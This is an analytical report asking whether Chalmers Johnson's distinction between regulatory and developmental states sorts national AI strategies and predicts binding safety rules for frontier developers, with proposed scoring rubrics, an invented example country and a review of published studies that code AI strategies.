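# Regulatory and developmental states: does Chalmers Johnson's distinction sort national AI strategies and predict binding safety rules for AI developers?

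## Johnson's distinction between regulatory and developmental states

In comparative political economy, a regulatory state sets and enforces the rules of competition but does not choose which industries the country will have. A developmental state picks the industries it wants and steers firms and money towards them. The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson gave the distinction its usual form in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and its predecessors from 1925 to 1975.

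Governments now take on both kinds of task in artificial intelligence. Many have a national AI strategy, meaning a published plan for AI together with the budgets and laws that carry it out. Some also place safety constraints on frontier developers, requiring the companies that train the most capable models to assess, reduce or report severe risks. Johnson's two types look like a plausible guide to which governments will constrain their own companies, but he was writing about industries such as petrochemicals and cars, so any prediction about AI safety rules has to be inferred from his argument about those industries.

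### The puzzle of Japanese growth

That argument was about how fast Japan grew. On an index where Japan's gross national product in 1951–53 is 100, it was 90 in the mid-1930s, 248 in 1961–63 and 664 in 1971–73. By the mid-1970s Japan had about 3 percent of the world's people and accounted for about a tenth of the world's economic activity.

Most explanations of Japan's growth at the time left out the government, and Johnson responded to each in turn. Some writers credited a Japanese talent for cooperation. Johnson replied that the Japanese had failed to cooperate for almost half of the period he studied, and that South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore were by then matching Japan's growth. Economists credited free markets, but one of them, Hugh Patrick, conceded that the standard inputs of labour and capital left more than 40 percent of output growth unexplained. Others pointed to special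 institutions such as lifetime employment. Johnson agreed that these had helped, but most dated only from the First World War or later, and the government had created or reinforced many of them. He had the least patience with the idea that Japan got a free ride on American defence, markets and technology. South Korea and Taiwan grew as fast while paying for large armies, and Japan's exports between 1953 and 1972 were about 11 percent of its national product, roughly half the figure for the industrial countries of Europe. Japan did import technology on a huge scale, but it did so through MITI, which brought Johnson to his own explanation.

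Johnson admitted that he could not prove that any particular Japanese industry would have failed to grow without industrial policy. He thought he could show a gap between the path an industry took with government help and the path it would have taken alone. Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, notes that empirical work on Japan has still not converged on whether the policies were effective. Johnson's classification doesn't depend on the answer, since a government can choose industries and push firms into them even if it is wrong about the benefits.

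### How and for what purposes a state intervenes

Johnson observed that all states intervene in their economies, for reasons that include national security, industrial safety, consumer protection, the prevention of monopoly, the environment, employment and the promotion of new industries. He therefore distinguished states by how and why they intervene rather than by how much.

Johnson's explanation is partly historical. In the countries that industrialised first, the state had little to do with the new forms of production. It added regulatory functions only towards the end of the nineteenth century, to maintain competition and protect consumers. In the countries that industrialised late, the state led industrialisation itself and so took on developmental functions. The motive was political at least as much as economic, because latecomers compared themselves with richer and better-armed rivals.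 Japan had a further reason, because treaties with the Western powers denied it control of its own tariffs until 1911. Its government could not protect young industries with import duties, so it concluded that it had to intervene directly.

Johnson used these histories to distinguish two orientations. A state with a regulatory, or market-rational, orientation attends to the forms and procedures of competition. His example was American antitrust law. Washington had many rules about the size of firms but took no view on which industries the country should have. The dominant feature of a state with a developmental, or plan-rational, orientation is that it sets substantive goals of this kind. Japan's goals changed over a century from "rich country, strong military" to high-speed growth, but one goal nearly always overrode the rest.

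The distinction has practical signs that are easier to observe than a state's orientation. A developmental state puts industrial policy ahead of its other economic policies. A regulatory state usually has no industrial policy, or does not acknowledge one, and tends to use trade policy to cement alliances. In Japan, the economic ministries drew the best graduates, drafted nearly all legislation and controlled the budget, and their senior officials retired in their fifties into powerful posts in industry and banking. In the United States, Congress made the main economic decisions, and people moved from business into government by political appointment. American policy change shows up in elections and open fights over bills, while Japanese policy change showed up in factional quarrels inside ministries, which foreigners who listened to politicians tended to miss.

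Johnson wrote of the orientation that *predominates* in a state, which leaves room for mixture. He thought the true American counterpart of MITI was the Department of Defense, because the two shared a strategic outlook, and this remark anticipates later writing on a hidden developmental state in America. He also saw the two countries begin to converge in the 1970s, as Japan took on a somewhat regulatory orientation while liberalising trade and America experimented with industrial-policy bodies such as the Department of Energy. When he wrote, he still judged Japan to be plan-rational and America basically market-rational. His definitions allow one government to do a great deal of both regulatory and developmental work, which makes it difficult to assign each country to a single category.

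Johnson distinguished developmental states from Soviet-type economies, which he called "plan-ideological." Those economies treated state ownership and central planning as values in themselves, regardless of any evidence of waste. Japan's planners had no such attachment. After 1868 the government ran enterprises directly for about fifteen years, encountered corruption and ineffective monopolies, and turned to collaboration with private firms because that worked better. State ownership is therefore a poor marker of a developmental orientation. A better one is whether officials judge their instruments by results and drop the ones that fail.

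The political scientist Giandomenico Majone later used "regulatory state" in a related but distinct sense for the European Union, and his use is easy to confuse with Johnson's.

### How MITI steered private firms

Because the firms were private, MITI needed a way to influence them. A Japanese commentator called the ministry the "pilot agency," a term that now refers to whichever body leads a developmental state's industrial policy.

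MITI's strongest means of control was allocating foreign currency. Japan was short of currency to pay for imports, and from 1937 until 1964 the government kept a foreign exchange budget in one form or another. A manufacturer who could not get dollars could not buy foreign machines or ore, and in Johnson's view controlling this budget amounted to controlling the whole economy.

Licences worked in a similar way. A 1950 law put the government in charge of technology transfers, and until the liberalisation of the late 1960s and 1970s no foreign technology entered Japan without MITI's approval. Officials scrutinised joint ventures and often altered the terms. They pressed foreign patent holders to accept lower royalties and delayed import programmes until MITI and its advisory committees agreed that the time was right for the industry concerned.

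MITI influenced credit less directly. As late as 1972, Japanese companies owned only about 16 percent of the capital they used, compared with about 52 percent for American companies. Japanese companies borrowed the rest, largely from city banks that had themselves lent too much and relied on guarantees from the central bank. The Indian economist Nasir Tyabji wrote in *Japanese Miracle* (1984), a critical review of Johnson's book, that the central bank came to depend on MITI's guidelines for how much capital each industry would need. Borrowing brought firms under MITI's guidance, and tax law made it cheaper than selling shares, because firms could deduct interest on loans but had to pay dividends out of taxed profit.

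These controls backed administrative guidance, the informal official direction for which MITI became famous. One important form was investment coordination, in which the ministry tried to settle how much new plant the firms in a strategic industry would build. MITI usually guided companies without giving orders, and only those that followed its signals got easy access to capital, tax breaks and quick approval of their plans. Sony and Honda ignored the signals and prospered without these benefits, though Johnson thought few other companies did.

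The results were striking, at least in the composition of trade. Textiles fell from about 30 percent of Japanese exports in the early 1950s to 8 percent in the early 1960s, while machinery rose from 14 percent to 39 percent. Even analysts hostile to MITI accepted that the government had started the move into heavy industry.

Still, MITI could withhold things firms needed, but it could not make them behave as its plans assumed. Shimamoto follows three industries in which MITI wanted a few large producers. For civilian aircraft, the government set up a single company in 1959 and held more than half of its capital by fiscal 1967. Six manufacturers built the parts as subcontractors and charged their costs plus a profit, so they had little reason to economise or to ask what airlines wanted. The company had a cumulative deficit of 8.6 billion yen by fiscal 1969 and lost another 14.5 billion the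 following year. In petrochemicals, MITI favoured large plants to keep newcomers out, but newcomers found ways round the policy, and overproduction led to a long slump. Computer makers rejected a national company, so MITI settled for cooperation in development and sales, with open competition in production. This was the only one of the three policies that worked.

### Why the same tools did less elsewhere

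Tyabji objected that MITI's tools held little that was new to an Indian reader. India had industrial licensing, controls on share issues, a foreign exchange act and powers over imports, yet its industry still performed poorly. He traced the problem to Johnson's idea of political economy, which dealt with the relations between government institutions and economic activity but neglected those between classes. The objection has force even for readers who reject his Marxist remedy. If India and Japan had much the same tools, the tools alone do not explain why their industries performed differently, and having them should not be enough to classify a state as developmental in Johnson's sense.

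In *Embedded Autonomy*, the sociologist Peter Evans (1995) compared the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s. He argued that a developmental state depends partly on a bureaucracy that is both autonomous and embedded in industry. Its autonomy comes from officials who enter by merit and expect long careers, which makes the bureaucracy coherent enough to pursue its own goals. Its embeddedness comes from the same officials' dense, regular ties with industry, through which both sides negotiate and renegotiate policy. Evans held that neither is enough alone, because officials cut off from business lack information and private partners to carry out their plans, while officials with close ties but no internal discipline cannot rise above the interests of particular firms. South Korea came near the ideal, and Brazil and India got only part of the way.

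Like Johnson, Evans thought it sterile to ask how much a state intervenes. He distinguished a "custodian," which prioritizes policing firms and preventing unwanted activity, from a "midwife," which helps new firms form through protection, subsidy or bargaining with foreign companies. Brazil and India devoted scarce administrative capacity to restrictive rules and state-owned computer production. Korea, which could build on firms it had already helped create, was freer to prod and support them. But Evans's custodian restricted firms for economic reasons, so his evidence that such policing slowed an industry has little bearing on rules against dangerous products.

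Alice Amsden's study of South Korea, *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), gives a different and in some ways more concrete answer. All late industrialisers subsidised industry, but governments in Turkey and India mostly gave the money away, while Korea's demanded performance in return. Business groups that borrowed at interest rates below inflation had to use the money productively rather than speculate with it, and those with a protected home market also had to export. Under this discipline of supported firms, a firm that fails to deliver results can lose its support. A speaker in the Lowy Institute's *How Asia Works (part II)* recounts that Korean firms had to file monthly export returns with the government after the coup that brought Park Chung Hee to power in 1961. The speaker contrasts them with Malaysia's carmaker Proton and Indonesia's aircraft maker IPTN, which faced no such test and performed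 poorly.

Amsden generalised the point in The American Prospect's *East Asia's Challenge* (1990). She observed that all the successful developmental states had disciplined labour, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan differed in disciplining business too. She was more tentative about why they could do so. For Korea she listed a civil service chosen on merit, militarism, a scarcity of raw materials and a student movement that kept the government honest, but she left the deeper historical causes open.

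The discipline Amsden described held firms to export and productivity targets, which measure output, and had nothing to do with preventing harm. But a ministry that can cut off a firm for missing an export target could use the same power against a firm that runs an unsafe plant, if it chose to.

### Two opposite predictions about safety rules

The literature disagrees about whether a developmental state would want to write binding safety rules. Johnson did not claim that one type of state writes stricter safety rules than the other. He listed industrial safety and environmental protection among the purposes for which all states intervene. He came close to the subject once, when he briefly compared how the two systems handle externalities, the costs that production imposes on people who have no part in it.

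Johnson argued that a plan-rational state has much more difficulty than a market-rational state in noticing harms outside its national goal. He compared it to an army, which judges a general first by whether he wins and only secondarily by what it took to win. Japan accordingly kept pursuing rapid growth long after its serious environmental damage was common knowledge. But Johnson expected a plan-rational state to deal with such a harm more effectively than a market-rational one once it shifted its goals to do so, and he cited how Japan and the United States handled pollution in the 1970s.

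This passage suggests two predictions about AI. The first is that a state committed to an industry will shield it from constraint. A government that has staked national standing on a domestic AI company, and has perhaps made it a national champion (its supported entrant in a strategic industry), will see a safety rule as a competitive handicap. Evans's work supports this prediction. The ties he described connected the state specifically to industrial capital and left out other social groups, including labour, so the people likely to bear a risk had no regular place in the negotiation. Johnson gave another reason to expect regulatory states to move first. He thought market-rational systems were better at handling critical problems of unfamiliar or unknown size, because rules, procedures and executive responsibility help to promote action. Severe risk from frontier AI seems to be a problem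 of that kind.

The second prediction is that a state with strong levers over firms will constrain them quickly. Its officials already know the industry, and companies already depend on its approval for money or licences, so it need not build a regulator from nothing or win a long fight in the legislature. It may not even need a statute, since administrative guidance can restrain a company without creating a binding rule that an outsider could count.

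Evans gives a reason to think this leverage does not last. By the end of the 1980s, the computer firms that Brazil, India and Korea had nurtured were strong enough to form alliances with multinationals such as IBM, and they needed the state less. If AI follows the same course, a developmental state has the most power over its developers while they are young and dependent, but that is also when it is likely to be most eager for them to grow.

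Johnson reconciled the two expectations by putting them in sequence, so that a developmental state delays while its old goal holds, then acts effectively after the goal changes. This may well be right as a description of Japanese pollution policy, but it is nearly impossible to refute as a prediction, because he gave no general account of what makes a state change its goal or how long the change should take. If a developmental state has no safety rules for AI, one can say that its goal has not changed yet, and if it has strict rules, that the goal has already changed. The distinction can be informative about safety rules only if someone measures a state's orientation without looking at those rules and commits to one of the two predictions before checking what the state has done.

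## Turning the distinction into a test for AI policy

The test uses three scores, two for a state's orientation and one for its AI safety rules. The scores are new to this report, though they draw on Johnson, Amsden and recent work on comparing AI policies. Another author could reasonably define them differently.

The main danger is circular reasoning, an old problem in this literature. In *Thinking About Developmental States in Africa*, the economist Thandika Mkandawire objected that the usual definition of a developmental state "runs the risk of being tautological," because scholars often infer that a state is developmental from its economic growth. By that definition, many African states would have qualified until the mid-1970s, then stopped qualifying when hard times ended their growth. Mkandawire wanted a definition that allowed for failure. He would count a state as developmental if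 it had a developmental ideology and seriously tried to use its administrative and political resources to pursue it, and he suggested tax effort and public spending as signs of seriousness.

A writer can easily make the same mistake with AI by calling a government regulatory because it passed an AI safety law. The claim that regulatory governments pass such laws would then be true by definition.

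### Two scores for orientation

Each state gets a developmental score and a regulatory score, both from 0 to 8. The higher score gives the predominant orientation, and a tie means that neither predominates. The scores are separate because a single scale running from one orientation to the other would assume that a state can become more developmental only by regulating less. Levi-Faur (2013), in *The Odyssey of the Regulatory State*, rejected the contrast between the two orientations and argued that a regulatory state may help to constitute a developmental one instead of replacing it.

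| Item | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| **Developmental score** | | |
| Named substantive goals for the AI industry | The government names the AI products or capacities it wants, in general terms | It adds targets or dates |
| Money directed to chosen firms or projects | It has announced the money, or paid out only small sums | It has paid substantial sums to firms or projects of its choice |
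| Pilot agency | Several bodies share the lead, or the lead body controls little that firms need | One body leads and controls money, licences or contracts that firms need |
| Discipline of supported firms | Support carries performance conditions | The government has cut off a firm that missed them |
| **Regulatory score** | | |
| Arm's-length regulators | Regulators exist, but ministers can direct their decisions | Regulators decide cases without ministerial direction |
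| General rules in place of case-by-case guidance | Published rules and informal direction both matter | Published rules settle most questions |
| Competition enforcement against favoured firms | The competition authority has investigated such firms | It has imposed penalties or remedies on them |
| Judicial review | Courts hear challenges to officials but seldom uphold them | Challengers regularly go to court and sometimes win |

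The developmental items follow the work that Johnson gave to an economic bureaucracy at the end of his book on MITI. In a passage excerpted in Yang's notes on the book, Johnson wanted officials to choose the industries to develop, choose the best means of developing them quickly, and supervise competition in the chosen sectors. Announcing a goal is the easiest part of such a policy, so it earns only two of the eight points. In *Political institutions and economic performance*, a later chapter on Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, Johnson explained that governments in these countries used plans to tell firms what they hoped for and also to set the criteria by which officials could change incentives or intervene in a particular company.

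Johnson added that exact fulfilment is a poor measure of such a plan. He thought results should normally exceed a good plan, but fall short of it when circumstances call for a shakeout, as they did after the 1973 oil crisis. The developmental score therefore does not depend on whether a government has met its AI targets. The item on discipline comes from Amsden. It is flawed because a government whose supported firms all perform well has no reason to punish any of them and can earn only one point.

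The regulatory items are based on the institutions that Johnson thought a developmental state had to keep in check. He wanted to restrict legislatures and courts to "safety valve" functions, mainly keeping interest groups from distorting the state's priorities but also restraining officials who go too far. He also preferred administrative guidance to detailed statutes, because no statute can anticipate every case and a detailed one limits officials' discretion. Active courts and general rules are therefore signs of a regulatory orientation, as is competition enforcement against a firm that the government wants to succeed. Yoshikawa's *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* traces the post-war conflicts between Japan's antimonopoly policy and its industrial policy, the kind of conflict this last item is meant to detect.

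The developmental items concern AI, while the regulatory items concern how the state handles business in general. This difference is deliberate, because few countries had a dedicated AI regulator when the first coding period ended, and counting such regulators would also bring safety rules back into the measure of orientation.

### A score for safety rules

The constraint score runs from 0 to 4 and covers the rules that apply to a state's own frontier developers.

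| Constraint score | Strongest measure in place |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Voluntary commitments or official guidance |
| 2 | A statute without usable penalties |
| 3 | Duties with penalties that the authorities can impose now |
| 4 | Power to block or withdraw a model on safety grounds |

A rule counts as binding if it scores 3 or more. Developers face no legal penalty for ignoring a rule that scores lower.

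The test gives no credit for a policy's length or detail, because these are separate from its legal force. Abbott and colleagues (2000) made the general point about international agreements in *The Concept of Legalization*. They distinguished how binding a rule is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives third parties to apply it, and they treated each as a matter of degree that can vary independently of the others. A more precise rule does not necessarily constrain people more than a vague one. In their example, drivers who normally travel at 50 miles an hour might slow down for a rule that says "drive slowly" but have no reason to slow down for a limit of 55.

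*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) applies the same separation to AI policy. It sets out 25 criteria and illustrates them with seven countries and the European Union. One criterion rates legal status from 1, for a strategy or white paper that creates no obligations, to 5, for a comprehensive statute with strong enforcement powers. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act each get a 5. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is detailed official guidance, but it gets a 2 because companies are free to disregard it.

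The top of that scale combines the form of a law with the strength of its penalties, so a statute without penalties has no obvious place on it. Prabhakar and colleagues cite one such statute, Japan's AI Promotion Act, to show that statutory status and coercive enforcement are different things. The constraint score gives these statutes their own level. It also treats a ministry's regulation backed by fines the same as an act of parliament backed by fines, since a developer that breaks either one has to pay.

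Prabhakar and colleagues are even more useful on what to score. They assess a whole portfolio of instruments, which can include laws, executive orders, strategies, official guidance, institutional mandates and budgets. Comparing one famous document per country can hide both strengths and gaps, because a binding law may leave important details to later guidance, and a voluntary framework may cover a practice that the country's best-known statute omits. They also tell the evaluator to list the instruments and fix a cut-off date before scoring. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to add a helpful document after a country has scored badly.

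The country scores here use the same approach, so the strongest applicable instrument sets the constraint score. They don't use the framework's overall total, a weighted average that gives each of five categories a weight of 0.2. One category covers innovation and economic growth, so a country with 2 for safety and 4 for the economic category would get the same contribution to its total (0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2) as a country with the two scores reversed. A test of whether promotion weakens constraint has to keep the two scores separate. Prabhakar and colleagues also advise readers to begin with the category results, and they have yet to apply the full framework to complete national portfolios.

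Their method assesses policy as written, not its enforcement. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) explains that an official announcement can establish a body's mandate, but only an evaluation or a record of decisions can show what the body has done with it. Each state therefore gets two constraint scores. The paper score treats every provision of an adopted law as if it were already in force. The operating score counts only the powers that an authority can use on the coding date, so it excludes fines that start later and orders from an office that does not yet exist. If only the paper score reaches 3, the state has rules that bind on paper.

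Each constraint score comes with a note of which harm the rule addresses and whether the rule covers any domestic developer. The harm matters because a government's power to withdraw a chatbot for political content is weak evidence of how it would treat a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a state handles these harms differently, each harm gets its own score. Domestic coverage matters because several laws apply only above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If no domestic company reaches the threshold, the government has restrained only foreign firms, with little burden on its own industry.

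The constraint score has a bias that is harder to remove, because it probably makes developmental states look less constraining than they are. A government that restrained an AI company only through administrative guidance would score 1. Prabhakar and colleagues concede that their preference for documented features can underrate soft law that strongly shapes conduct. Any known case in which officials informally stopped or delayed a model should therefore be included as evidence alongside the score.

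### Keeping the orientation scores honest

Both orientation scores exclude AI safety rules and the bodies that administer them, to avoid circularity. A new AI safety office therefore does not count as an arm's-length regulator, however independent it is. Withdrawing a grant counts as discipline of a supported firm if the company missed a production or performance target, but not if it failed a safety test.

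Hindsight can make the test circular again, because someone who already knows whether a country passed a binding AI law will notice its independent agencies and busy courts if it did and its subsidies if it did not. Orientation is therefore coded twice, from evidence up to the end of 2022 and again for 2025–26. The 2022 scores are used to test the prediction, because most rules aimed at frontier developers came later. The 2025–26 scores show whether the state has changed. AI rules still have to be excluded from the evidence for both periods, because China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021.

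In a federation, each government needs its own score. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, while its states supply many of the binding rules for particular uses. Prabhakar and colleagues exclude subnational law unless the evaluator declares a wider scope in advance. Excluding state law would omit too much here, but adding it to the federal score would credit the federal government with decisions it did not make. The European Union presents a similar difficulty, since it can regulate a company whose growth a national government is funding. Scoring the EU and that government as one actor would make a conflict between them look like a mixed orientation within a single government.

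Budgets matter for the reason Mkandawire gave. Almost any government can publish an ambitious AI strategy, and Tran warns that ethical language in one is not by itself evidence that the people affected can influence decisions. The same caution applies to industrial promises. A fund announced in a strategy but not funded in a budget earns at most one point.

Some evidence will be missing, especially where ministries guide firms in private. Prabhakar and colleagues give their lowest score only when a defined search supports the conclusion that a provision is absent, and mark an item "not scorable" when the search cannot settle whether it is. With missing evidence, an orientation score can be a range. A state with 5 points and one unscorable item has a developmental score between 5 and 7.

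Prabhakar and colleagues also want two evaluators to score each country separately and calculate their agreement before discussing the scores. Only one evaluator scored the countries below, so a one-point lead is weak evidence of a predominant orientation.

### What would count against the usual prediction

The usual prediction from Johnson's distinction is that more developmental states will have less binding AI safety rules. A predominantly developmental state should therefore have a constraint score below 3, and a predominantly regulatory state should score 3 or more. Of any two states, the one with the higher developmental score should not also have the higher constraint score. Only the order of the scores matters, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4.

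The strongest evidence against the prediction would be a state that was clearly developmental in 2022 and now has binding rules in operation that cover severe risks from a domestic developer's models, especially if the government also funded that developer. Binding rules that cover only content or only foreign companies would be weaker evidence. The prediction also fails if a clearly regulatory state has its own frontier developers and leaves them without binding rules. A regulatory state with no such developers is less informative, because its government may see nothing to regulate.

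Correct predictions do not by themselves show that the distinction works. If six of eight governments had no binding rules, someone who had never heard of Johnson could get six right by predicting "no binding rules" every time. The distinction is useful only if it helps to identify the two governments that do have binding rules.

If a developmental state had strict rules for AI developers, that would also support the rival prediction, that states with strong levers over companies constrain them quickly. Separate evidence that the state's goal had changed before the rules arrived would be needed to show that it followed Johnson's sequence of delay and then action.

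### Scoring an invented country

Ardovia is an invented country with three AI companies. Its 2021 strategy set the goal of a domestic language model by 2025, which earns 2 points. The government promised two billion crowns in the strategy, but the budgets for 2021 and 2022 provided only 100 million, all of it for the three companies, so funding earns 1 point. The industry ministry runs the programme and allocates the computing time that the companies need, which earns another 2 points. Its grants carry yearly milestones, but no company has yet lost one, which earns 1 point. Ardovia's developmental score for 2022 is 6.

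Ardovia's telecoms and data regulators run their own investigations, but a minister can overrule them, so Ardovia scores 1 point on this item. It scores 0 for general rules because companies settle most questions in private talks with the industry ministry. It gets 2 points because the competition authority fined one of the three companies in 2020, and 1 point because courts hear complaints against officials but rarely uphold them. The regulatory score is 4, which makes Ardovia predominantly developmental by two points. Changing the score on any one item by one point would not alter that result.

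By 2026 the government has paid the promised money in full and dropped a company that missed its milestones. The developmental score rises to 8, while the regulatory score stays at 4. Ardovia has also opened an AI safety office with statutory independence, but the rule against circularity forbids coders from raising the score for arm's-length regulators because of it.

The office counts toward the constraint score. A 2025 law allows it to withdraw any model that poses a severe risk and exceeds a threshold of training compute, so the paper score is 4. But the government has not issued the decree that sets the threshold, so the office cannot yet act against anyone, and the operating score is 2.

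Ardovia's law contradicts the usual prediction, but for now its practice fits it. If the decree sets a threshold that one of the two remaining companies exceeds, Ardovia will become a strong counterexample, because it will be a developmental state with the power to stop a company it has funded. If no domestic model reaches the threshold, the law will bind only foreign developers, and most of the evidence against the prediction will disappear.

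## What published studies of AI strategies found

Several research teams have sorted national AI strategies by coding their texts. Two used categories close to Johnson's, and their data can help show whether governments that do more to promote AI regulate it less.

### Development, control and promotion

Papyshev and Yarime (2023) collected 41 strategies. They dropped seven because they had no English text and three, including France's, because they covered more than AI. The remaining 31 dated from 2017 to 2021.

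They measured each text in two ways. For the first, they coded by hand what each government proposed to do, which gave 13 functions in three themes. Development covers research, AI in public services, digital infrastructure and national challenges such as healthcare. Control covers ethics, regulation, data and national security. Promotion covers skills, support for companies, public awareness, international cooperation and financial support. A theme's share is the percentage of the functions in a strategy that belong to that theme. Ireland's strategy had eight functions, two from development, two from control and four from promotion, so promotion's share was 50 percent.

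They also ran a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. They chose to have three groups and named them after the three themes. The final classification gives the two methods equal weight, as in their calculation for Lithuania:

| | Development | Control | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand coding | 20% | 40% | 40% |
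| Topic model | 34% | 29% | 35% |
| Average | 27% | 34.5% | 37.5% |

Lithuania therefore counts as a promotion state, but only just. Hand coding tied promotion with control, and the topic model put promotion one point ahead of development. New Zealand was also classed as a promotion state, although the topic model assigned more than 70 percent of its strategy to control. Hand coding must have favoured promotion over control by more than 40 points, so the two methods gave nearly opposite results, and averaging them hid the disagreement.

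The "development" group included China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and several formerly communist countries in Europe. The "control" group included most EU states. The "promotion" group included the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India.

The development group looks much like Johnson's developmental states. Papyshev and Yarime describe governments that choose a path for the technology and then get companies to follow it. But their themes group the activities of a developmental state differently. They count direct government funding as promotion, although Johnson and Amsden both treated money as one of the state's main sources of power over firms. They count data policy as control, although one of its main aims in these strategies was to supply AI developers with large open data sets.

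This probably explains some odd placements. Papyshev and Yarime describe promotion states as indirect facilitators that trust industry to organise itself, which describes Singapore poorly. The Dutch institute Clingendael, in *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), describes a government that picks niches where it can keep an edge and concentrates its efforts there. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Singapore has also committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and set a target of 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028. Most of this came after the strategy that Papyshev and Yarime coded, so they could not have counted it, but a government that picks niches, funds them and sets dated targets is acting like a developmental state.

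Saudi Arabia's placement in the same group as Ireland and New Zealand is even less credible. The German research institute GIGA lists it with China, Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates as an autocracy with a state-led model of AI governance. The Saudi strategy may well cover skills and partnerships with business, but that does not mean the state plays a passive role.

Using shares also creates the same trade-off as a single scale. The three shares must add up to 100 percent, so a strategy's development share can rise only if its control or promotion share falls.

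### Strategies that were both entrepreneurial and regulatory

*Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) identifies 1,829 separate measures in the AI strategies of 22 countries and the European Union, using documents available by the end of 2020. Public investment was by far the most common kind, with 816 measures. Laws and other direct regulation accounted for 158.

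They defined four types of state by asking whether a government intervenes strongly or weakly, and whether it mainly wants to stimulate AI or contain its risks:

| | Stimulate AI | Contain risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong intervention** | Entrepreneurial | Regulatory |
| **Weak intervention** | Market-oriented | Self-regulation-promoting |

The entrepreneurial state, a term the study takes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, is close to Johnson's developmental state. The study's regulatory state uses laws, oversight bodies and monitoring to protect the public, which is closer to Majone's sense of the term than to Johnson's. The United States, Johnson's model regulatory state, scored higher as a market-oriented state (0.58) than as a regulatory one (0.38).

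These are fuzzy-set scores. Membership of a fuzzy set is a matter of degree, from 0 (fully outside) to 1 (fully inside), rather than all or nothing. A man 1.80 metres tall might score 0.7 in the set of tall people. A score above 0.5 means that a strategy is more in the set than out of it. Each strategy gets a separate score for each type, and the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a strategy can score high on two types.

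Thirteen strategies scored above 0.5 as entrepreneurial and thirteen as regulatory. Ten were in both groups: those of China, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway and South Korea. Seven were in neither. Only six were in exactly one group, whereas most should have been if the two orientations were opposites.

A correlation uses the full scores instead of a cut-off at 0.5. It runs from −1, when one score always falls in a straight line as the other rises, to +1, when they rise together. The average entrepreneurial score across the 23 strategies is 0.497 and the average regulatory score is 0.528. For each strategy, one takes its distance from each average and multiplies the two distances. Sweden is well below both averages, so it contributes a positive number: (0.10 − 0.497) × (0.18 − 0.528) = 0.138. Japan is above one and below the other, so it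 contributes a negative number: (0.79 − 0.497) × (0.30 − 0.528) = −0.067. The products add up to 0.681. The squared distances add up to 1.504 for the entrepreneurial scores and 0.995 for the regulatory scores, so the correlation is

r = 0.681 / √(1.504 × 0.995) ≈ 0.56.

At least on paper, governments that planned to do more to promote AI also planned to do more to regulate it. If developmental and regulatory states were opposite ends of a single scale, the correlation between the two kinds of plans would be strongly negative.

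This may only reflect how many measures each strategy listed. Djeffal and colleagues defined their types by the number of measures of each kind, so a government that listed many measures could score high on both types. France's strategy leaned heavily towards direct regulation and new institutions, two of the three features of their regulatory type, yet it scored only 0.33 as regulatory. It had only 21 measures in total, against 219 for China.

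Of the countries Djeffal and colleagues name, Austria (10 measures), Sweden (21) and France have the shortest lists. Without these three, the correlation falls to about 0.35, which chance could easily produce with only 20 strategies left. The objection is therefore strong. It also weakens Djeffal and colleagues' conclusion that the main divide is between active and passive states, since a short document can make an active state look passive. They were surprised to find Austria and Sweden so low.

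But a single scale still doesn't fit after accounting for length, because it would imply a negative correlation and even the reduced correlation is positive. The fairest test would recompute the scores from the share of each strategy devoted to each kind of measure.

Three of the states covered later in this report show how far the two scores can come apart:

| | Entrepreneurial | Regulatory | Measures |
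|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.79 | 0.30 | 164 |
| South Korea | 0.73 | 0.54 | 114 |
| China | 0.71 | 0.75 | 219 |

Their entrepreneurial scores are almost the same, and Papyshev and Yarime put all three under development, but their regulatory scores differ widely. The length of the strategies does not explain this difference, because Japan listed more measures than South Korea and still scored much lower. South Korea barely counts as both entrepreneurial and regulatory, since its score of 0.54 is in a band that Djeffal and colleagues call unstable. Governments with a developmental orientation seem to differ considerably in how much they plan to regulate.

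The direct regulation in these strategies included immigration laws to attract skilled workers and rules on cybersecurity and data protection, so a high regulatory score does not necessarily show concern for safety. Djeffal and colleagues therefore coded public responsibility separately. They counted measures that protected rights and social interests, gave affected people a say, or used AI to pursue social values. These made up 400 of the 1,829 measures, or 22 percent. The share was well above average in Germany and Lithuania and below average in Japan, Hungary and Russia.

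This share was largely unrelated to state type, except that entrepreneurial states devoted somewhat more of their measures to using AI for social ends. Both entrepreneurial and regulatory states had significantly more responsibility measures in total, but most of these relationships disappeared when Djeffal and colleagues looked at shares, as one would expect if longer lists contained more of every kind of measure.

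### Newer typologies

Later studies cover more countries but agree less about how to classify them. *How countries write their AI futures*, published by Antoine and Chalmers in LSE Business Review in May 2026, uses x.Machina, a database of AI policy that the two co-founded. It scores the latest strategy of each of 56 countries on eight themes, such as ethics, growth and public services, and groups countries with similar profiles into four "archetypes".

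One study tested the idea that national AI strategies follow an American, a European or a Chinese model, and found little support for it. The United States shared a group with Britain, Denmark, Brazil and Bangladesh, while China shared one with India, Japan, Greece and Singapore. The third group, which gave more weight to ethics and regulation, included South Korea, Saudi Arabia, France and Germany. The fourth, which included Finland and the United Arab Emirates, had strategies with little content on any theme.

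| | Papyshev and Yarime | Antoine and Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| China | Development | Economic and public-sector themes |
| Japan | Development | Economic and public-sector themes |
| South Korea | Development | Ethics and regulation |
| Singapore | Promotion | Economic and public-sector themes |
| Saudi Arabia | Promotion | Ethics and regulation |
| United States | Promotion | Growth, with climate and data |

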